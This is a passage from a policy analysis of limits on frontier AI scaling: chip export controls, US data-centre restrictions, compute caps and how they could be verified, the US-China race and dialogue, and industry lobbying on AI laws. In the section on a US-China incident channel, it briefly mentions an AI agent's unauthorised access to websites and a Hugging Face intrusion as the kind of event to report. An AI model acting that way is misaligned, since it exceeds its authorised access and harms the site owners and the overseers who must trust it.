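The rule allows research and small models but makes frontier training on rented chips impractical without a licence. It is the closest thing to a limit on scaling in American law, though the department may grant licences, and data centres used only for commercial recommendation systems can claim an exemption.

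The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced chips is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that its regulations did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had this authority. It now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along.

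Congress may tighten curbs on chip sales. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act. The bills are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. An earlier version that Lau and colleagues describe would have made the ban permanent.
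- The Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines by companies such as ASML, after a period of negotiation with American allies. The companies would need permission to service restricted machines in China.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

### What the controls cost Chinese developers

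Before the controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Chinese manufacturers have replaced only part of that supply. The best evidence from inside a developer is a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. In it, DeepSeek's founder said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had received 16,000, or 8%. Huawei could make about 750,000 chips that year for all of China's AI companies, and he expected the shortage to last around three years.

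Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and returned to Nvidia's for training, while using Huawei's to run finished models. This suggests that chip numbers alone understate the loss, because a chip that runs finished models well may work poorly for training. The same article compares a delivery of 10,000 H200s with the clusters used for the GPT-4 generation, and notes that American developers now use systems of over 100,000 chips.

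The delay in months is much harder to estimate. A developer with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long for the same training run, but it can instead train a smaller model or find more efficient methods. If a Chinese model appears six months after an American one of similar ability, the gap may also reflect differences in money, data or research skill. The request for 3.4 million chips indicates very large unmet demand, although companies that expect rationing may ask for more than they need.

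Smuggling adds to the uncertainty because smuggled chips do not appear in licensing records, and slow enforcement gives smugglers a long time to move them. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026.

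The evidence still suggests that the controls have kept large Chinese developers from buying much of the computing they otherwise would have. It does not show that the controls have reduced scaling worldwide. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, but Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue because other customers were already waiting for its latest chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If Nvidia is right, other companies, including American developers, will use the chips that China cannot get. A policy that slows Chinese companies may therefore help American ones scale faster.

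### Data centres at home

American governments have been much less willing to restrict computing for their own developers. The largest attempt so far was in Texas. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit, and the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving power connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that permitting resumed on 16 November, but that by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause on connections.

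Many of the projects that the pause affected might never have gone ahead, so counting all the requested power as construction that Texas stopped would greatly exaggerate the effect. ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. In June, the head of the state's utility commission said that much of the demand would not come. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded 373 projects with a combined demand of 302 gigawatts from its first group study.

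Developers with their own power supply could keep building. Kern mentions a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without the grid, and cites Epoch's estimate that the last two Abilene buildings began operating around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that some construction permits also went through during the second pause, and that the regulator said it had then suspended them. After permitting resumed, SpaceX, under which the White House now lists xAI, obtained a permit for a $24 billion data centre. The connection pause probably delayed some projects and encouraged other developers to build gas plants on site. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium until the legislature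 passes stricter rules, so a longer halt is possible.

Local voters were more consistent. On 3 November communities in ten states voted on 41 data-centre measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the most common measure was a cap on electrical demand, usually 25 megawatts. The first six Abilene buildings have about 25 times that capacity, so such a cap would keep out a frontier training campus. Other measures imposed pauses as short as 180 days.

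The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six places that banned construction and halted planned facilities. One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day. The headline exaggerates the reach of these votes, which were local. They can stop a project at a particular site, but a company can usually build in another town. State law also often protects projects that already have approval. Owners of completed data centres may gain, since the limits reduce new competition and could raise rents. A large developer with approved sites would then have an advantage over a newcomer.

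At the start of December, Congress sent Trump a bill that would make construction easier, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, and he had said he would sign it (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*). The Senate's version sets a two-year target for major environmental reviews, which now take more than four years on average, and gives opponents 150 days to bring many legal challenges (EC&M, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Accelerate Energy Infrastructure Development*). Large data centres would have to pay more of the cost of the grid upgrades they cause. That would protect other customers' bills, but the added cost is unlikely to make a company that can spend $24 billion on one site cancel it.

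Blum (2026) calls the act a major boost to the AI boom in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*. KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that Republicans blocked votes on a set of amendments after Oregon's two Democratic senators pushed for an amendment to ban data centres on public land. Crowell & Moring note that a bill by Representative Greg Landsman would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. This bill would also make growth more expensive without capping it.

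### Shortages without a regulator

Developers already face limits that governments did not impose. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. If their factories are fully booked, Nvidia cannot complete more chips, whatever permits its customers hold. Power is also short, because a new transmission line may take a decade while a company can order chips in months. Microsoft cut its spending forecast in October, apparently because computing capacity was delivered late.

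Shortages of chips and power can slow even a company with plenty of money, but they do not make development safer in the way a deliberate limit could. Scarce chips go to the highest bidder or the customer with the oldest contract, not to the most careful developer. High prices also encourage suppliers to build more factories and power plants, so a shortage tends to end without anyone deciding that it is safe to go faster.

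Delays caused by chip and power limits can also overlap. If Texas delays a data centre for three months but its chips would have arrived three months late anyway, the pause adds no delay. A restriction on power slows scaling further only when power is the scarcest input. No public evidence shows that a frontier developer shrank or postponed a training run because of the Texas pauses or the November votes.

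### Capping or licensing training compute

A government that wanted to restrain its own developers could limit training compute directly, either by capping the number of operations used to train a model or by requiring a licence for large training runs. The licence could carry conditions, such as outside testing of a smaller model first. A cap is harder to dispute because it applies whether or not a particular model is dangerous, but it also blocks safe models. Neither the EU nor the United States has adopted a general cap or licensing requirement. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations triggers extra duties for developers but does not limit how much compute they can use.

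Verification could begin with a register of chips. Manufacturers would report each sale, owners would report each transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the register listed them. Parts of such a system already exist for foreign policy reasons. The November rule requires monthly reports on some exports, including the number of chips, their power and their final destination. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Eastland reports that Nvidia now requires some cloud companies abroad to use software that can locate its chips for government audits, although Nvidia's industry group had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

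Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can calculate the most training it could have done. Ten thousand H200s at the peak speed above would need at least 116 days to perform 10^26 operations. If inspectors visited every three months and the number of chips never grew, they could rule out a complete run of that size at that site between two visits. The developer could still spread the run over several sites, or use less precise arithmetic, which makes the chips about twice as fast.

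Electricity records can show that a large cluster is working, but not what it is doing. Power use tends to rise and fall during the day when a cluster serves customers and to stay steadier during a long training run, but a developer could disguise the difference by running both at once. Inspectors would also need logs from the chips and a way to check that nobody had altered them. The register would not include chips sold before it began or smuggled since, and Megaspeed shows that this gap could matter.

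### The erosion of a fixed cap

Better training methods weaken a fixed cap on training compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a given amount of compute can do what originally took three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. If they become six times as efficient each year, the multiple after two years is 36. The table applies both rates to a cap of 10^26 operations. The "worth" columns show how many operations it would have taken to match a training run at the cap using the original methods, and the "needed" columns show how low the cap would have to be to keep capability constant.

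| Years after the cap begins | Worth, at 3× a year | Cap needed, at 3× a year | Worth, at 6× a year | Cap needed, at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Supporters of a cap can reply that a regulator could lower it. The law might let an agency revise the cap each year, as central banks revise interest rates, instead of waiting for the legislature. Researchers also often have to test a new method in a large training run before they know whether it works, so a cap on large runs would probably make some improvements harder to find and may therefore stay effective for longer.

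Lowering the cap gets harder over time, however. At the faster rate, the cap in the third year is so low that 750 H200s could reach it in about 18 days. Inspectors would have to watch clusters of a few hundred chips, which are owned by universities and ordinary companies and are much easier to hide than a campus in Abilene. The agency would also have to estimate efficiency gains that developers keep secret. Companies that had bought chips under the old limit would oppose each cut.

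Developers would also have more reason to look for gains outside the cap. The compute used in reinforcement learning is hard to count because the model may learn from only some of the attempts it generates. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. A rule that counted only the training step would include three-quarters of the compute if the developer trained on every attempt, but less than a quarter if it trained on one in ten. The cap would have to count the discarded attempts too, and inspectors would have to tell them apart from work for customers.

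Computing at run time is a harder problem because a training cap does not apply to it. A developer can give a finished model more time to work, and can also run thousands of copies that check one another's results. For the example model, generating 45 trillion tokens takes as many operations as its first stage of training did. A developer could use several times that much computing on research without training a larger model.

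A limit on the number of chips a company may use at once would cover training, reinforcement learning and run time. The November remote-access rule works this way for Chinese companies because it counts computing power rather than the operations in a training run. A similar limit on an American developer would restrict how many customers it could serve as well as how fast it could scale. Better algorithms would still let the developer do more with the chips it had.

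## Does a rule in one country only move the race elsewhere?

A limit on American developers' chips would leave developers in other countries free to scale, and opponents of restraint in Washington usually make this their main objection. Suppose each firm in the two-firm example stands for a whole country's industry, and country A imposes an expected penalty of 35 on racing while country B imposes none. Firm A would get 46 by racing alone and 5 by racing against firm B, so it paces whatever firm B does, and firm B keeps racing.

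| | Firm A | Firm B | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule: both race | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| Penalty in country A only | 9 | 81 | 10% |

The rule halves the danger but gives firm B most of the prize. Firm A loses 31 and firm B gains 41. But if firm B skipped tests that firm A used to run and so created a 20% risk on its own, country A would have given up its lead for no gain in safety. Its regulators could then inspect only companies that had fallen behind, and its diplomats would have less to offer in exchange for restraint abroad.

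However, the example assumes that firm B can take 90% of the prize as soon as firm A slows down. If firm B lacked the chips to take more than 60%, firm A would still get 36 by pacing, slightly less than the 40 it gets when both race. The objection therefore depends on how close the followers are to the leader and how well they could manage alone.

### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

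In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones. The gap might grow to nine months if American companies blocked "distillation", which means training a model on a better model's answers. Ahmed also links a delay at Zhipu, a large Chinese developer, to its loss of access to chips.

According to Inc. Russia, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, made a similar estimate in April. It judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier.

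The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a more dramatic result from Bloomberg Intelligence in October. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of questions and tasks, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The gap was 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. But score gaps tend to shrink as all models approach full marks, and DeepSeek's model still missed about 14% more points than Anthropic's. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

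The estimates in months are more useful here, because a government that slows its developers needs to know how much time it has. But they compare models that outsiders can test, and American companies keep some of their best models private, so the real lead may be longer. A six-month lag also means a larger difference in capability when progress is fast.

DeepSeek publishes the parameters, or weights, of its main models, so its results also give a rough idea of how far open-weight models trail the leading models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. No government can recall the copies, and a shutdown order to the developer would not stop people from running them.

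### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

If Chinese developers make much of their progress by learning from American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower does its own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows. It also learns from the leader through what Gan calls diffusion, which closes about 11% of the gap each month.

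In the main case of Gan's model, the follower catches up 12 months after the leader stops completely. Diffusion alone would halve the gap in about six and a half months but never quite close it, because the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. The follower's own research closes the rest. Amodei wrote that a slowdown longer than the American lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead, but in Gan's model the leader can stop for twice as long as its lead before the follower catches up.

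Those 12 months are an assumption that Gan took, along with the initial lag, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then calculated that diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress, so the 81% doesn't show that Chinese developers depend on American ones to that extent. The catch-up time also changes greatly with the follower's resources. A follower that started six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. If the model is roughly right, export controls on chips give the United States more room to slow its own developers.

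There is some evidence that Chinese developers depend on American ones in practice. Distillation requires access to the leader's models, so a rule that delayed the release of American models would give Chinese developers less to copy. Such a rule might preserve the American lead better than a limit on training, since American developers could continue research in private, but it would also do less to slow the race.

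Chinese developers are also learning to manage with less American hardware. DeepSeek announced in late September that it was working with Huawei on software for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek also claims that V4.1 Flash needs only a quarter of the high-bandwidth memory that the previous generation used to keep track of a conversation, according to Inc. Russia. That helps DeepSeek run finished models, but it is little evidence that the company can train a frontier model on Chinese chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

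A slowdown can also backfire because of its timing. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk, imposed only on the leader's developers, lowers the danger from those developers but raises it for the world. The ceiling delays the leader mostly near the end, when models are most capable, which lets a racing follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead leaves the follower with a smaller gap to close later.

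These results support a slowdown of some months, or rules that improve safety without slowing development much, but not a halt of several years in the United States while China continues, because China's own research would eventually put it ahead.

American politics may not permit even the shorter slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that Americans judge the race more by perceived threats than by measured capability, and often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. If no lead is ever large enough, the advice to get further ahead first becomes a permanent reason not to regulate. That advice also encourages American developers to go faster.

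### Moving the work abroad

A developer might also respond to an American rule by moving abroad. Researchers can change countries fairly easily, but a frontier developer also needs data centres, electricity and tens of thousands of chips. Its existing computing contracts may make it hard to leave, and the US government can refuse export licences for chips going to many foreign sites.

President Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that the government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wants them built in the United States, but a ban would also remove one way for companies to avoid a future limit on training.

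How easily a developer could escape a rule also depends on what the rule covers. If the United States required a permit for training on American soil, a company could avoid it by training in the Gulf. A rule on every model sold in the United States would still apply to that company, and to Chinese developers that sell there. But it would not stop people from downloading open-weight models or affect sales elsewhere.

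### What China requires of its own developers

China controls the release of AI models more tightly than the United States does, although people who raise this objection often treat Chinese developers as unregulated. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer such services to the Chinese public must use lawful training data, protect personal information and prevent prohibited content, including content that threatens the state. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

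Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, the developer assesses the model by asking it at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In practice the assessment works much like a licence for release.

The test mostly concerns political and social content, however, and a model could pass it while being very good at attacking computer systems. The Measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese developer can train as large a model as its chips allow. Chinese officials can hold back a product, which would help if China ever agreed to restrain frontier development, but its present rules do not slow the race.

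### The European market and the Brussels effect

In Europe, the objection is instead that most leading developers are based elsewhere. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptical members of the European Parliament made this point in response to von der Leyen's call for pacing. A rule that slowed only France's Mistral AI would barely affect the race, but the EU would also have little to lose, because it is not ahead.

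The EU has a market that foreign developers want to sell in. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide, even where no law requires it. Her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) lists five conditions for this: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a regulated activity that cannot easily move away, and a product that companies cannot cheaply make in different versions for different regions.

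Apple has responded to EU rules both by changing its products worldwide and by changing them only in Europe. EU law required phones to use a common charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple began changing its iPhones worldwide in 2023 because a separate European iPhone would have been wasteful. EU competition law also forced Apple to allow rival app stores. Apple at first allowed them only in Europe, since it could change the software by region at little cost.

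An EU rule about training would probably affect the model that everyone else uses, because no developer is likely to pay for a second frontier training run just for Europe. Developers can much more easily vary filters, features and launch dates by country. The AI Act sets no limit on training. Its strongest power, to restrict or withdraw a model, applies at release, when developers can treat Europe separately.

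The Act may still change testing worldwide. A company that evaluates a model for the AI Office also has the results for its American launch, and the Code of Practice covers development as well as release. If a European evaluation led a developer to correct a fault in the underlying model, customers everywhere would benefit. An EU limit on speed would be harder to extend to other countries. Even if the EU admitted only firms that kept to the limit, its share of revenue appears to be far below the 38% needed to stop the race in the two-firm example.

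### Products that reached Europe late

Developers have delayed or withheld several AI products in Europe. Most of these cases began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, but people often cite them as proof of the drawbacks of regulation.

| Product | What happened | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
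| Google Bard | Reached the EU about four months after the United States and Britain | Privacy |
| Meta AI | Reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch | Privacy |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Licences since 2024 have excluded companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU about five months after the United States | Competition |

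Privacy law was the most common cause. Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected and used personal data, and OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy after making changes. In June 2024, Ireland's authority asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta then postponed its assistant in Europe, saying the product would be second-rate without local data.

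Apple blamed the delay in bringing Apple Intelligence to European iPhones on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, which requires Apple to open parts of its system to rivals. The update that ended the delay also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so translation may explain part of the wait.

Press reports at the time pointed to privacy law and the use of Europeans' data, rather than the AI Act, as the reasons for Meta's decision about its multimodal models, which work with images as well as text. The Act may still have contributed, because Meta complained about European regulation in general and a company may prepare for duties before they begin.

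None of these disputes visibly slowed frontier training. Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest model until then, less than six weeks after pausing its plan to train on European posts. In August 2024 X agreed before an Irish court to stop using certain European posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and xAI released Grok-2 within a week. Those models had probably finished most of their training before the disputes, so the disputes may still have had a small effect on later ones. But the regulators had restricted one source of data, and both developers had plenty of others.

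Europeans also lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but that was the result of the American export-control order.

### The US–China dialogue

If neither the United States nor China will slow down alone for long, they would have to slow down together. Trump and Xi Jinping took a small step in that direction in Washington in September 2026. According to the government statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government mentioned a limit on development in its statement.

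On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

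Even an alert channel between the United States and China would depend on domestic rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, perhaps including an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Federal reporting in the United States is still voluntary, so the US government could not reliably warn China of an event like the Hugging Face intrusion unless a developer chose to report it.

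Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might restrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he gave no details or timetable.

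Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent also said that competition would continue and that American developers needed to keep their lead.

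The Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place separately from the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He told a panel that China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which gives it less reason to accept a freeze.

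### What a mutual limit would need

A mutual limit must apply to something each country can measure in the other. Capability is a poor choice, because a government could hide its best model or dispute the test. The number of advanced chips in use is easier to check. The two countries would still have to agree on where to set the limits, since freezing chips at present numbers would preserve American developers' very large advantage, while an equal ceiling would require the United States to give it up.

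Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, would have each country declare its computing power, let inspectors count chips, and confine training to audited data centres. But the inspectors might also learn about military work or find weaknesses that a spy could use. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, so it probably makes an agreement look easier than it would be.

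Each side must also be able to respond to cheating in time. In Gan's model, the response is to restart development. If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, so the leader has that long to find out and respond. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that resumes after two years would need only 5.7 months.

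A shorter warning time requires more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. Once it falls below 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping. In the main example this happens after 18.9 months. Other assumptions give other limits:

| Case | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
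| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not even at the start |

The exact number of months depends on what Gan assumes each country gains from cooperating, and on a fixed 12-month window for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. The general finding that a pause on research alone becomes harder to enforce as computing power grows depends less on these assumptions. Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than any case in the table. Freezing the number of chips as well would address the cause, since a cheating country could not speed up simply by waiting.

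Gan finds that racing by both countries remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is worthwhile, because neither would gain by stopping alone. Affordable monitoring therefore makes an agreement possible but does not ensure one.

Other countries could also undermine a limit that two countries agree on. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes two rival groups: Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, with 26 signatories, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July and which has 37 members. If Washington and Beijing both paused, a developer in another member country could keep training if it could get enough chips. The two governments would therefore also have to restrict chip supplies to third countries, which would require the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

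## How far do the developers shape the rules?

Two governments can agree on a limit only if each is willing to impose one at home, where the companies it would bind help write the rules. Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies use their position to shape those rules to benefit themselves or preserve their power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. An official who hears from companies every week and from the public once a year may come to favour the companies without noticing.

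Regulators can consult companies without being captured by them. A regulator that wants to count the compute used in reinforcement learning, for instance, has to ask developers how many attempts they discard. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the danger of policymakers who know they lack expertise seeking it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interest in the answer. A company can also sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, as in the two-firm example, where each firm does better when both have to go slowly.

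A rule that suits an industry does not prove capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, drawing on earlier work by Carpenter. Better evidence would be a documented request, a matching change to the text, and some sign, rarely on record, that legislators would otherwise have kept the old wording.

Tran and colleagues looked for "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the material they submit. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Companies do not seem to be overloading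 the public record with citations. However, the study did not measure whether agencies changed their rules in response to comments, and it could not include private meetings.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier law offers the clearest documented case of a developer changing a text. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to turn off models they controlled. The bill lost some of its force in August 2024, and its successor, SB 53, left out much of the rest:

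| Provision | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Penalties before any harm | Yes | Only for an imminent threat | Yes, but only for breaches of disclosure rules or the developer's own framework |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Required | Not required |
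| Outside audits | Required | Required | Not required |

Anthropic had asked for the first two changes in a July 2024 letter, urging legislators to drop the planned division and sharply limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. Wiener said he had accepted amendments to address the concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although some parts remained "concerning or ambiguous to us" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley still opposed the bill (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

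Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only very large models. The two bills differed mainly in what they required of developers, which suggests that model size was not his only concern. Between the two bills, an expert group he had appointed issued a report favouring transparency, so he may have followed its advice rather than the companies'.

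The link between lobbying and SB 53 is less certain. An earlier version required outside audits. Legislators removed that requirement in early September 2025, and Anthropic endorsed the bill within days. Technology companies had opposed compulsory audits elsewhere as too burdensome, but that does not show who persuaded the legislators to drop the requirement.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The industry had lobbied against the stronger version, but Hochul could also cite the benefit of matching California's law.

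### The European texts

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. As legislators considered adding some, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3, then its leading model, was not in itself a high-risk system. TIME magazine published the paper in June 2023. The text the European Parliament adopted that month did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk, but it gave their providers separate duties. OpenAI got the classification it had asked for, but Microsoft and Google had argued for much the same, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's paper mattered.

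In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules, and Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was advising Mistral. The industry and its allies narrowed the rules. The final AI Act kept binding duties but applied the safety duties only to models with systemic risk, while the European Parliament's version had applied them more widely.

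Developers also had their own workshops with the experts who drafted the Code of Practice. The second draft required signatories to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Meta publicly attacked the draft code in February 2025, and the third draft, in March, moved discrimination to a list of further risks for signatories to consider. Again, the timing doesn't prove that the companies caused the change.

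The Digital Omnibus allows a better test, because companies had put their request in writing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay to both the AI Act's high-risk rules and its rules for general-purpose models. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose rules, which matter most for scaling. That delay also has another explanation, since the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late.

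### The campaign for preemption

American developers asked Congress for more rules in 2023 and for fewer state rules in 2025. That March, Axios (2025) reported that the leading companies were talking less about danger and more about growth and competition with China. The same month, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later, House Republicans proposed the ten-year moratorium. It is not known whether OpenAI's request influenced them, and in any case the Senate removed the moratorium almost unanimously.

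The industry's main estimate of what state laws cost comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that Schruers leads. In November 2025, it calculated that preempting those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on CCIA's own assumptions that companies would adopt AI faster without state laws and become more productive as a result. If the effect on tax revenue were half as large, the saving would fall to about $320 billion.

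The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 such laws enacted in 2025, and only one of the three frontier laws, California's, had been signed when it published the estimate. The $600 billion figure is therefore almost useless as a measure of the cost of regulating frontier developers.

Lobbying has not given the companies the federal law they wanted. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act drew opposition from industry groups as well as civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In May, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The narrower preemption in the FRONTIER Act is not necessarily the industry's work either. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* recommended a similar exchange of federal safety rules for narrow preemption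 as a good deal for people who want stricter oversight.

The companies have had more success with the executive branch. After industry objected, Trump postponed his order on frontier models in May 2026 and signed a weaker version in June. These events followed one another within weeks, which is good evidence that the companies influenced the order, though the final wording may also reflect disagreements inside the administration.

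### Lobbying and election money

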